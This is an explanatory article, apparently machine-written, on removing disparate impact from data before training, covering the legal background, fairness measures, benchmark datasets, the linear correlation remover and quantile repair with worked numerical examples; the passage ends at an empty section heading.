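# Removing disparate impact by decorrelating features before training: what changes in the data, what it costs, and whether the gains survive noise

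## Disparate impact, proxy features and repair before training

Disparate impact occurs when a selection process applies the same rules to everyone but selects members of one group far less often than members of another. The term comes from American employment law. Computer scientists later applied it to machine learning models, which learn from past records to predict outcomes, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Such a model can disadvantage women or a racial minority even when its inputs leave out sex and race, because other information in the records serves as a proxy for them.

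One family of remedies changes the records before a model is trained on them, so that they contain less information about group membership. In the usual notation, S is the protected attribute, the group characteristic on which decisions should not depend. X is the features, which are the other recorded information, and Y is the outcome the model learns to predict.

### Griggs and the 80% rule

The disparate impact doctrine dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965, when the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company gave Black workers jobs only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four other operating departments. It then ended this explicit restriction but required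 a high school diploma to transfer out of the Labor Department. New hires who wanted to work in any other department also had to pass two aptitude tests.

Neither requirement mentioned race, so the Court looked at who could meet them. In 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In a separate case, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery of tests that included two of Duke Power's. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily, and the company had never studied whether diplomas or test scores were related to job performance. The Court held that the Act forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can show that they relate to the job. Lawyers call this exception business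 necessity, and it means that disparate impact is not illegal in itself.

*Griggs* set no numerical threshold. One came seven years later, when four federal agencies adopted the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (the EEOC is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Act's employment provisions). Under the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, in EEOC (1978), enforcement agencies generally take a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The quantity behind the rule is the disparate impact ratio:

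P(favourable decision | disadvantaged group) ÷ P(favourable decision | other group)

Suppose an employer selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, so the employer fails the rule. Selecting 40 women would raise the ratio to 0.8. Selecting only 37 men would raise it to about the same level without helping any women, and the ratio does not distinguish between the two changes.

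The guidelines treat the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb. If an employer hires 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, and the EEOC accepts that a gap based on such small numbers may not count as adverse impact. It also accepts that a ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. Computer scientists mostly dropped these qualifications. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", but they adopted 0.8 as a fixed threshold because an algorithm needs a definite target. The ratio remains a standard research measure, although, according to the federal personnel agency OPM, the Justice Department declared the guidelines unlawful in June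 2026.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The disparate impact ratio compares these rates by dividing one by the other, but researchers usually report violations of demographic parity as a difference. If the rates are 30% and 50%, the ratio is 0.6 and the difference is 20 percentage points. The choice of measure matters when favourable decisions are rare. At rates of 3% and 5%, the ratio is still 0.6, but the difference is only 2 points.

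Equalized odds compares mistakes across groups. It requires every group to have the same true-positive rate (the share of people with a good actual outcome who get a favourable decision) and the same false-positive rate (the share of people with a bad actual outcome who get a favourable decision). Checking it requires knowing the actual outcomes.

Either condition can hold while the other fails. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants. In group A, 60 would repay and 40 would default; in group B, 30 would repay and 70 would default. One lender with perfect foresight approves exactly the people who would repay. Another approves 45 people in each group, starting with those who would repay.

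| | Approved, A | Approved, B | True-positive rate, A and B | False-positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 60% | 30% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Equal approvals | 45% | 45% | 75% and 100% | 0% and 21% |

The first lender satisfies equalized odds and has a disparate impact ratio of 0.5. The second satisfies demographic parity, but turns away 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 15 in group B who will default.

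Perfect foresight is not what causes the conflict. A group's approval rate equals its repayment rate times its true-positive rate, plus its default rate times its false-positive rate. If both groups have the same true-positive rate *t* and the same false-positive rate *f*, the gap in approvals works out as

(repayment rate in A − repayment rate in B) × (*t* − *f*)

With *t* at 80% and *f* at 20%, the lender approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap closes only if the groups repay at the same rate or if *t* equals *f*, in which case approval is unrelated to repayment. So when recorded outcomes differ by group, useful predictions cannot satisfy both conditions.

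That choice depends largely on how far one trusts Y. If Y records whether people repaid their loans, demographic parity can mean making loans that won't be repaid. But if Y records whom a prejudiced manager promoted, equalized odds defines the model's errors as departures from that manager's decisions. Feldman and colleagues have the second case in mind when they remark that lower accuracy may be the desired result if the original accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination.

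### The standard datasets

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few public datasets. The most common is Adult, drawn from a 1994 United States census database, with 14 variables on about 48,000 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, which about 24% do. It serves as a stand-in for credit scoring, where lenders use similar techniques. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, computed the disparate impact ratio in the data before training any model. The ratio was 0.36 for women against men, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.38, and 0.60 for non-white against white people.

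COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use to classify defendants by their likelihood of reoffending within two years, and the dataset of the same name holds records on 7,214 people. COMPAS became famous through a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica. According to the summary of the findings in *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022), the score was about equally accurate for Black defendants (67%) and white defendants (69%). But Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk, and white reoffenders were almost twice as likely as Black reoffenders to be wrongly labelled low-risk. Overall accuracy does not show these differences, which violate equalized odds.

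German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants whom a bank classed as good or bad risks. Besse and colleagues found a disparate impact ratio of 0.77 by applicants' origin, but the sample is so small that the confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87. This is not enough to establish that the bank fell below the 80% line.

Newer work often uses tasks built from the American Community Survey, a large yearly questionnaire from the US Census Bureau. The tasks include predicting whether a person has a job, has public health insurance or has an income above a threshold. Each record includes a state and a year, so researchers can train a model on one state or year and test it on another, which Adult's single snapshot from 1994 does not allow.

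### Proxies, and why deleting S does little

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about the protected attribute S, as the diploma did in *Griggs*. Feldman and colleagues take the case to show that using proxies with the same effect is functionally no different from using S openly.

Some proxies are obvious, such as the "relationship" column in Adult, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The harder cases come from combinations of weak proxies. If three features each match a person's group 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them identifies the group 78% of the time. With nine such features, the figure is 90%. Real features overlap more than this, so the gain is usually smaller, but a model that combines dozens of columns can still infer the group when no single column reveals it. This can happen even if the model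 isn't trained to predict S. If S helps to predict Y in the training records, so does any combination of features that reconstructs S, and training will tend to pick it up.

Deleting the S column therefore tends to do little to reduce disparate impact. In 2020, Besse and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset by training three kinds of model to predict income: logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability), a decision tree, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees and was the most accurate of the three. With gender among the inputs, the models' predictions had a lower disparate impact ratio than the 0.36 in the data, so training had widened the disparity. They then removed gender and trained the models again, using ten different splits of the data into training and test sets. Disparate impact and accuracy barely changed.

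The result is more striking because they had already dropped the most blatant proxy, the "relationship" column, while cleaning the data, as redundant with gender and marital status. They suggest that the models probably reconstructed gender from other variables, and marital status, occupation and weekly hours were apparently enough. The experiment shows only that these models could do without the gender column in one dataset where men and women differ in many recorded ways. Deleting S could change more where the other features have little to do with it.

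They ruled out two other simple remedies on the same data. Cutting the number of men in the training set to roughly match the number of women barely changed the pattern. They also tried a version of the "testing" method that French courts accept as evidence of discrimination, in which an investigator changes only a person's recorded gender and checks whether the decision changes. A model can pass that test for every person and still select women at a far lower rate than men, because the proxies stay the same when the recorded gender changes.

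### Correlation and independence

If the remaining features are the problem, a natural next step is to weaken their connection with S. The amount of protection this gives depends on what "connection" means.

Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. Each person has a deviation on each quantity, which is how far they are above or below its average, and covariance is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive if high values of one quantity tend to go with high values of the other, and negative if they tend to go with low values. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the quantities' typical spreads), which removes the units and puts the result between −1 and 1.

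When S has just two values, coded 0 and 1, covariance takes a very simple form. If *p* is the share of people with S = 1, then

covariance of X and S = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average of X where S = 1 − average of X where S = 0)

Zero correlation between a feature and S therefore means only that the two groups have the same average on that feature.

Independence is a stronger condition. It requires every value of the feature to be equally common in both groups, so that knowing the value gives no information about S. Suppose everyone in group A earns $50,000, while half of group B earns $20,000 and the other half $80,000. Both averages are $50,000, so the correlation between income and group is zero. A lender who approves incomes above $70,000 approves half of group B and nobody in group A. If the lender lowers the cutoff to $40,000, everyone in group A is approved, but still only half of group B.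 A decorrelated feature can therefore still produce a large disparity, and the cutoff can determine which group it favors.

If the features are jointly independent of S, any model that uses only those features will select both groups at the same rate, apart from chance variation in a finite sample. This guarantees demographic parity, but equalized odds must then fail whenever the groups have different outcome rates and the predictions are better than chance, as the arithmetic of the loan example shows.

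The two main transformations are the correlation remover, which subtracts from each feature the part that a linear regression predicts from S, and the quantile repair of Feldman and colleagues, which gives each feature the same distribution in every group.

### Before, during or after training

Both are forms of pre-processing, which Islam and colleagues define as repairing biases in the data before training a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. In-processing changes the learning procedure, for instance by penalising a model during training for unequal selection rates. Post-processing changes only the trained model's predictions. Besse and colleagues tried a simple form of post-processing on Adult. They kept the usual cutoff for men and changed the one for women until the disparate impact ratio came close to 0.8. Overall accuracy fell modestly, and false positives among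 women clearly rose.

Pre-processing is appealing largely because whoever holds the data can repair them once and hand them to someone else, who can then train any model. Feldman and colleagues credit this freedom for their method's accuracy relative to its rivals, since a user can pick the strongest classifier available. They change only the features and leave the labels, Y, as they are, to preserve as much predictive information as possible. If the labels record past discrimination, the model therefore still trains on them.

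The same separation also limits what the repair can do. No model exists yet, so there are no predictions or errors to inspect. A pre-processing method can target the relation between X and S, and through it selection rates, but it cannot directly control true-positive and false-positive rates, which depend on a particular model's predictions. It also cannot determine in advance how a later model will use any trace of S left in the data. Islam and colleagues tested pre- and post-processing methods with five kinds of model each. The balance of accuracy and fairness after pre-processing could vary noticeably from one model to the next, while post-processing was not sensitive to the choice of model.

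## How the linear correlation remover works

The correlation remover shifts each person's value on a feature by an amount that depends on their group, so that the groups have the same average. Suppose an employer has six job applicants. Those in group A have 2, 4 and 6 years of experience, and those in group B have 6, 8 and 10. The averages are 4 and 8. If the employer adds two years to every record in group A and subtracts two from every record in group B, both groups have the values 4, 6 and 8.

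The two groups become identical here only because their values were already equally spread out. In general, the method guarantees only that the groups' averages will be equal.

### The algorithm

With S coded as 0 for group A and 1 for group B, the procedure has four steps:

1. Centre S by subtracting its average from each person's value. Half of the applicants are in group B, so the average is 0.5, and centred S is −0.5 in group A and 0.5 in group B.
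2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the feature from centred S. Its slope is the adjustment coefficient, *b*.
3. Subtract *b* times centred S from each person's value on the feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other feature, then delete the S column.

In symbols, a person with value *x* and group *s* gets the new value

x′ = x − b(s − s̄)

where s̄ is the average of S. The slope *b* is the covariance of X and S divided by the variance of S. When S has two values and a share *p* of people have S = 1, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The same factor appears in the covariance, so it cancels, and *b* is simply the gap between the group averages. Here *b* is 4, and each person moves by half of that.

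Centring keeps the feature's overall average at 6 years and makes groups of different sizes move by different amounts. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, shows that with two groups, each person's value moves by the gap in averages times (*p* − *s*), where *p* is the share of people in group B and *s* is 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in group A. If 10% of the applicants were in group B, everyone in group A would gain 0.4 years and everyone in group B would lose 3.6.

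This lopsided split follows from what the method minimises. The user guide Fairlearn's *Preprocessing*, which documents an open-source Python library of fairness methods, states the problem as follows, with *z* for the new values and *n* for the number of people:

minimise Σ (zᵢ − xᵢ)² subject to (1/n) Σ zᵢ(sᵢ − s̄) = 0

The condition on the right requires the new values to have zero covariance with S. Of all the values that meet it, the method uses those with the smallest total squared change from the originals. With two groups, this means shifting everyone in a group by the same amount, because any solution must close the gap between the group averages, and moving some members of a group further than others only adds to the sum of squares. How the gap is divided between the groups depends on their sizes. In the 10% case, shifting each group by two years gives an average squared change of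 4 per person. Shifting the majority by 0.4 years and the minority by 3.6 gives only 1.44, because few people make the large move. Minimizing the total change therefore changes the records of minority members the most.

EleutherAI proves the general case with geometry. A feature can be treated as a list of numbers, one per person, and it has zero covariance with S when that list is at right angles to centred S. The nearest such list is the original minus its component along centred S. This equals the residual from a linear regression of the feature on S, plus a constant that preserves the feature's average. The solution for one feature doesn't depend on the others, so the algorithm can treat features one at a time.

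### Partial repair

The repair strength, alpha, blends the transformed values with the originals:

final value = alpha × x′ + (1 − alpha) × x = x − alpha × b(s − s̄)

The second form shows that alpha simply scales the shift. The covariance that remains is the original covariance minus alpha × *b* × the variance of S. Since *b* times the variance of S is the original covariance, this leaves

(1 − alpha) × original covariance

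At alpha = 0.5, the applicants' experience becomes 3, 5 and 7 years in group A and 5, 7 and 9 in group B. The gap between the group averages halves, from 4 years to 2, but the correlation falls by only about a third, from 0.77 to 0.52, because the feature's overall spread shrinks along with the covariance.

*Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019) uses a version of the method in which the scale is reversed, so a lambda of 0 means full removal and a lambda of 1 means no change.

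### What zero correlation guarantees

At full strength, the remover gives both groups the same average on every feature. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features, so a group's average score is the same weighted sum of its feature averages. A linear regression trained on the transformed features therefore gives both groups the same average prediction, whatever its weights and whatever the outcome Y. The averages match exactly only in the data on which the employer fitted *b*. In new data they will differ somewhat by chance, even if the population is the same.

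The same fact limits what a linear model can learn about S. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information about a concept from the data inside language models, proves that the groups have equal averages on every feature if and only if no linear predictor of group membership has a lower expected loss than a predictor that gives everyone the same answer.

Here "loss" is a penalty for wrong predictions, and the result holds for every convex loss, including squared error and the loss that logistic regression minimises. The proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, replacing each person's score with their group's average score never increases the expected loss. If the groups have equal averages, everyone then gets the same score. So for every linear predictor, some constant prediction has an expected loss at least as low.

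Neither the proportion of wrong guesses nor a decision based on a cutoff is a convex loss. Suppose the applicants have 4, 6 and 8 years of experience in group A and 2, 8 and 14 in group B. The averages are 6 and 8, so *b* is 2, and the transformed values are 5, 7 and 9 in group A and 1, 7 and 13 in group B. Both groups now average 7 and the correlation is zero, but group B is still more spread out.

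| Cutoff | Selected before, A and B | Selected after, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 0 and 1/3 | 0 and 1/3 |
| Above 4.5 | 2/3 and 2/3 | all and 2/3 |

The transformation changes nothing at a cutoff of 10 and creates a disparity at a cutoff of 4.5. The rule "above 10 means B, otherwise A" also predicts the group better than chance, since it is right for four of the six applicants.

The guarantee is weaker for logistic regression than for linear regression. According to Fairlearn, the method should work best with linear models and generalized linear models, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression computes the log-odds as a weighted sum, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert them into a probability. The groups have equal average log-odds, but the curve can make their average probabilities differ. For example, if the log-odds of approval are the transformed experience minus 9,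 both groups average −2, but the average probability of approval is 21% in group A and 37% in group B.

He and colleagues simulated a case where such a gap remained. They generated two features whose distribution differed between two groups and trained a logistic classifier to predict a binary outcome. With the raw features, one group made up 76% of the people assigned the first outcome and 37% of those assigned the second. After full removal, the shares were 63% and 53%, whereas demographic parity would have made them equal. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81%.

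### Why it differs from deleting S

When Besse and colleagues deleted gender from the Adult data, their models' disparate impact barely changed. A small regression shows how this can happen and what the correlation remover does differently.

Of the first six applicants, those in group A have 2, 4 and 6 years of experience, and those in group B have 6, 8 and 10. Suppose their previous employer paid everyone $20,000 plus $1,000 per year of experience, and paid each member of group B an unjustified extra $6,000. Average pay was then $24,000 in group A and $34,000 in group B. We can fit four linear regressions that predict pay, each from a different set of inputs.

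| Inputs | Weight on one year of experience | Average predicted gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| Experience and S | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Experience only | $1,900 | $7,600 |
| Experience after half-strength repair | about $2,090 | about $4,180 |
| Experience after full repair | $1,000 | $0 |

The regression gives experience its true weight of $1,000 when S is included, and almost double that when S is left out. People with more experience tend to be in group B, so a larger weight on experience partly reproduces the $6,000 premium. Experience then acts as a proxy for S, and three-quarters of the gap remains. Full repair prevents this because the transformed experience is uncorrelated with S. The regression can't use it to reproduce the premium, so the weight returns to $1,000.

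The first and last rows match because of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Suppose we subtract from some of a regression's inputs whatever a linear regression predicts from the rest. Regressing the outcome on the remainders gives the same coefficients that those inputs had in the full regression. The correlation remover does this subtraction with S as "the rest". Some economists used to remove the time trend from each data series before running a regression, while others added time as an input. In 1933, Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh settled the dispute by proving a version of the theorem, which showed that the two methods are equivalent. Michael Lovell extended the result to arbitrary sets of inputs in 1963.

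He et al. give their own proof for transformed features, which applies to linear regression at full strength. The proof doesn't hold for logistic regression, but they found that the coefficients were similar in practice.

So a model trained on the transformed features has the same weights as one that controls for group membership, but without the group term. Of the $10,000 gap in pay, $6,000 was an unjustified premium, and $4,000 reflected group B's four extra years of experience. Full repair removes both. People who consider experience a legitimate reason for higher pay will think the method overcorrects, but those who think group A was unfairly kept from gaining experience may disagree. The regression cannot determine which view is right, because the method removes every average difference between the groups.

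The transformation also gives applicants with the same experience different predicted salaries. With 6 years of experience, an applicant from group A has a transformed value of 8 and a predicted salary of $31,000, while an applicant from group B has a transformed value of 4 and a predicted salary of $27,000.

Half-strength repair halves the covariance but leaves 55% of the predicted gap that remains when S is simply deleted. Training can partly offset the repair by increasing the weight on the weakened proxy, which here rises to about $2,090. Alpha therefore determines how much covariance is left in the data, but the disparity left in the predictions also depends on the model and the outcome. Anyone who chooses an alpha between 0 and 1 needs to train the model and measure that disparity.

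The *Fairness* guide for scikit-lego, another open-source Python library, shows a similar pattern in real data. Its example predicts the typical house price in 506 areas of Boston. Two columns describe each area's Black population and its share of "lower status" residents. With all columns included, the share of old homes had a weight of 0.02. Deleting the two sensitive columns changed the weight to −1.27, apparently because the share of old homes was acting as a proxy for them. Using a linear filter instead of deletion gave a weight of −0.06. The filtered model matches the first only roughly, partly because the guide rescales the features after filtering them.

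### More than two groups

If there are several protected columns, the algorithm regresses each feature on all of them at once and subtracts the combined prediction. For an attribute with several categories, such as race, He and colleagues use a 0/1 column for every category except one, whose members have 0 in all the columns. Full removal then gives every category the same average on each feature.

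The result depends on how the groups are coded. If three groups are numbered 0, 1 and 2 in a single column, the regression fits a straight line through their averages. If the groups are equally large and average 4, 10 and 4 years of experience, the best line is flat, so *b* is zero and the remover leaves the feature unchanged.

If the only protected column is a 0/1 marker for one group, the remover can leave the other groups with different averages. An example in Fairlearn's guide, which uses hospital records of patients with diabetes, removes the correlation between African American race and three features, including time in hospital, after dropping the columns for all other races. This equalises the averages of African American patients and everyone else taken together, but not those of, for example, Asian and Hispanic patients. Suppose three equally large groups average 4, 6 and 8 on some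 feature, and the only protected column marks the first. After full removal, the averages are 6, 5 and 7. The marked group matches the combined average of the other two, which are still 2 apart.

Combinations of attributes raise a similar problem. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. White men and Black women average 6 years of experience, while white women and Black men average 4. Men and women both average 5 years, as do white and Black people. With one column for sex and one for race, the regression has nothing to remove, and the two-year gap between white men and white women remains. Adding a third column, equal to 1 only for Black women, would allow the regression to remove the differences between all four groups' averages.

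Leaving such columns out reduces the amount of data needed. Five binary attributes define 32 combinations, and a method that estimates a feature's distribution in every combination needs enough people in each. The correlation remover needs only five slopes per feature because it ignores how the attributes combine. He and colleagues count the smaller data requirement as an advantage over distribution-matching methods. Their algorithm took less than 200 milliseconds on the Adult data, which has about 45,000 people and 103 features.

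S can also be a number, such as age. The regression then removes only the linear part of a feature's relation to S. A feature that rises until middle age and then falls by the same amount may have no correlation with age, in which case the method will leave it unchanged.

### Negative years and fractional diplomas

Transformed values no longer have quite their original meaning. In the first example, the remover would change one year of experience to −1 years for a new applicant from group B.

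Yes-or-no features change even more visibly. Suppose that 60% of group A and 20% of group B have a diploma, and that the groups are equally large. The column contains 1 for people with a diploma and 0 for everyone else. The gap in averages is −0.4, so the method subtracts 0.2 in group A and adds 0.2 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diploma | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| No diploma | −0.2 | 0.2 |

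Both groups now average 0.4. Values such as 1.2 are not possible diploma counts, but rounding the column would restore the original zeros and ones and undo the repair. The decimal values also differ by group, so a nonlinear model such as a decision tree could use them to recover S.

The same happens with one-hot columns, the usual way to store a category such as occupation. Each occupation has its own column, with a 1 for people in that occupation and a 0 for everyone else. The algorithm shifts each column separately. If the dataset has a column for every occupation, each person's values still add up to 1, but some may be negative.

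He and colleagues argue that the features nevertheless remain almost as interpretable as before. Across the German Credit, COMPAS and Adult datasets, the average correlation between a transformed feature and its original was 0.993 to 0.994. This figure is less reassuring than it looks. If a feature's correlation with S is *r*, its correlation with its own transformed version is

√(1 − r²)

A value of 0.994 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.11. The average is therefore high mostly because typical features in these datasets were only weakly correlated with S. It can hide large changes to a few strong proxies, which need the most repair and change the most. In the experience example, *r* is 0.77, and the transformed values have a correlation of only 0.63 with the originals.

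On the same three datasets, He and colleagues reported that models trained on their features were more accurate than earlier fairness methods at the same level of fairness. They also trained separate models to guess S from the predictions. On Adult, always guessing the larger group was right 67% of the time. The guessing models did no better than this with predictions from logistic regression. They reached 72% with predictions from a random forest, a nonlinear model that combines many decision trees, so the linear guarantee did not carry over to it.

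### Software and the need for S

Several libraries offer the method. It is called InformationFilter in scikit-lego (*Source code for sklego.preprocessing.projections*) and CorrelationRemover in Fairlearn, which added it in version 0.6.0. Both libraries and the company Holistic AI explain alpha in almost the same words, which suggests a common origin. Some papers credit the method to Feldman and colleagues, but their repair is a different algorithm.

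Fairlearn's version centres S before fitting the regression, but scikit-lego's filter does not. The scikit-lego filter makes each feature orthogonal to the raw S column, which means that the products of their entries sum to zero. This gives zero correlation only if the user has centred the data first. If S is coded 0 for group A and 1 for group B, the filter leaves group A's experience at 2, 4 and 6 years but changes group B's from 6, 8 and 10 to −2, 0 and 2. Group B's average goes from four years above group A's to four years below it.

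Fairness software is often poorly documented. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked what users could learn from the documentation of 20 methods. According to their table, only five methods, including Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover, had a plain statement of whether they guarantee fairness. Even so, the release notes for Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* list a correction to the formula in CorrelationRemover's documentation.

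To transform a new person's record, the software needs the average of S and the slopes from the original fit, along with that person's own value of S. Fairlearn's transform function requires the same columns as the fitting step, including the protected ones, which it then deletes. scikit-lego and Holistic AI also require group membership at both stages. An employer scoring a new applicant with 9 years of experience must therefore know the applicant's group, because the 9 years become 11 for group A and 7 for group B. If the recorded group is wrong, the value shifts in the wrong direction.

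The method in *LEACE* needs S only at the fitting stage, to find a linear transformation of the features that removes their covariance with S. The user can then apply the same transformation to people whose group is unknown, but it changes the data more. If experience is the only feature, the only such transformation gives everyone the same value, because there is no other information about whose value to raise or lower. With several features, the method mixes them and discards the one combination that carries the linear information about a binary S. EleutherAI points out that when S is known for everyone, subtracting the regression prediction achieves zero covariance with a smaller change.

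## How quantile repair works

Feldman and colleagues' quantile repair equalises both the average and the spread of a feature across groups, while the correlation remover equalises only the average. Each person's new value depends only on their rank within their own group.

### Ranks and the median distribution

For a single feature, the method has three steps:

1. Find each person's rank, which is the share of their group with the same value or a lower one.
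2. At each rank, look up every group's value and take the median of these values. The medians form a new distribution, the "median distribution".
3. Replace each person's value with the median distribution's value at the same rank.

In symbols, F_s(x) is the rank of the value *x* in group *s*. The quantile function F_s⁻¹(u) works in the other direction and gives the value at rank *u*. The median distribution A and the new value x′ are then

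F_A⁻¹(u) = median over all groups *s* of F_s⁻¹(u)

x′ = F_A⁻¹(F_s(x))

With two groups, the median is the midpoint between the two values. Take the applicants with 4, 6 and 8 years of experience in group A and 2, 8 and 14 in group B, whose unequal spread the correlation remover left in place:

| Rank in group | Original, A and B | Correlation remover, A and B | Quantile repair, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
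| Lowest | 4 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Middle | 6 and 8 | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 |
| Highest | 8 and 14 | 9 and 13 | 11 and 11 |

After quantile repair, every cutoff selects the same share of both groups. Quantile repair changes the records more than the correlation remover does, moving the six values by 10 years in total instead of 6. The two methods give identical results when two equally large groups differ only in their averages, as with 2, 4 and 6 against 6, 8 and 10.

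Any model, linear or not, that uses only the repaired feature will satisfy demographic parity in the repaired data. With several features, the method repairs each one separately, so combinations of them may still differ between groups.

### The test-score example

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the method with invented scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. Both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), so a given rank is the same number *z* of standard deviations from the average in each group. The midpoint between 550 + 100*z* and 400 + 50*z* is 475 + 75*z*, so the repaired scores in both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75.

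A woman with a value of 750 and a man with a value of 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average. Repair gives both of them 625, which is two standard deviations of 75 above the repaired average of 475. The paper places them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the average of a normal distribution is about the 97.7th.

If the groups were equally large, the correlation remover would subtract 75 points from every woman's score and add 75 to every man's. The same two people would have scores of 675 and 575. A college with a cutoff of 625 would admit 6.7% of women and 0.1% of men. After quantile repair, it would admit 2.3% of each.

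Quantile repair keeps the order of people within each group. Feldman and colleagues value this because an employer can still choose stronger applicants over weaker ones. The order between groups can change a lot. For example, a woman and a man who both scored 500 end up with 437.5 and 625, because 500 is a below-average score for a woman and an excellent one for a man. This change makes sense if the test understates men's ability and rank within the group is the better guide, but it discards real information if the test measures everyone equally well. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach resembles selection practices that have come under legal scrutiny.

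The method can also rank people within groups defined by an attribute that correlates with S, instead of by S itself. Feldman and colleagues cite the Texas rule that admits the top 10% of every high school class to the University of Texas, which ranks students within their school, and school correlates with race. To cover several protected attributes, the method can rank people within each combination, such as Black women, if every combination has enough people.

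### Why the target is a median

A feature could have the same distribution in every group if everyone had the same value, but it would then be useless. Feldman and colleagues want a common distribution that is as close as possible to the originals. They measure closeness by earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that values must travel to turn one distribution into another. For a single feature, the cheapest way to do this is to match values by rank, so the distance between distributions P and Q is

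d(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)| du

The target distribution should minimise the sum of its distances to all the groups. Because the integral treats every rank separately, the best target at each rank is the median of the groups' values, which minimises the sum of absolute differences. Suppose three groups have 4, 6 and 14 years of experience at some rank. Moving them all to the median, 6, takes 2 + 0 + 8 = 10 years of movement. Moving them to the mean, 8, takes 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. The medians never fall as rank rises, so together they form a valid distribution.

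With two groups, this argument allows any target between the two values, not just the midpoint. If the values at some rank are 8 and 14, any target from 8 to 14 takes 6 years of movement in total, even 8, which leaves the first group unchanged. The midpoint is the only best target if we minimize squared distance instead. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual target in these terms, as the mean of the groups' quantile functions. The mean and the median are the same for two groups but can differ for three or more.

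Both targets give a small group as much weight as a large one. *Geometric Repair for Fair Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Dai and colleagues, 2023), which repairs a model's scores rather than its inputs, instead weights the mean by group size. If the group with 14 years makes up 10% of applicants, the weighted target is 8.6 and the unweighted one is 11. Weighting reduces the total squared change, but the minority's values move further than the majority's, as they do with the correlation remover.

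### Partial repair

Full repair can remove information necessary for a model's predictions, so Feldman and colleagues offer two methods of partial repair. In both, the repair strength lambda runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair).

Geometric repair blends the old and new values:

final value = (1 − lambda) × *x* + lambda × x′

This partial repair preserves rank within each group, because *x* and *x′* put the group's members in the same order. It also moves each group's distribution exactly a fraction lambda of the way to the median distribution, measured by earth mover's distance. At lambda = 0.5, the women's test scores average 512.5 and the men's 437.5, so the gap falls from 150 points to 75.

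The disparate impact ratio does not follow lambda so neatly. Men are the disadvantaged group in this example, and the ratio of their admission rate to women's depends heavily on the cutoff:

| Lambda | Ratio at a cutoff of 450 | Ratio at a cutoff of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At lambda = 0.9, a college with the lower cutoff passes the 80% rule, and one with the higher cutoff fails it badly. Small differences in average and spread between the groups produce large relative differences among the few people at the top. Anyone using a lambda below 1 for a selective process therefore needs to check the ratio at their actual cutoff.

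Combinatorial repair uses only values that occur in the data. At each rank, it lists the groups' values in order and moves each person's value part of the way towards the middle of the list. This suits ordered categories, such as levels of education, where a value halfway between two levels may have no meaning. With two groups the list has only two entries, so in their experiments Feldman and colleagues moved people's values along a list of all the feature's valid values instead.

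Combinatorial repair can reverse the order of people within a group. Suppose the people at one rank in five groups have 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 years of experience, and those at a higher rank have 1, 2, 4, 11 and 12. One group has the 10 at the lower rank and the 11 at the higher rank. At half strength, its member with 10 years moves halfway from fifth place to third, landing in fourth, and gets 9. Its member with 11 years starts in fourth place, and halfway to third rounds down to third, so that person gets 4 and now appears less experienced than the other.

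Feldman and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that combinatorial repair becomes steadily fairer as lambda increases. In their experiments, the two kinds of partial repair gave similar results.

### Testing a dataset for disparate impact

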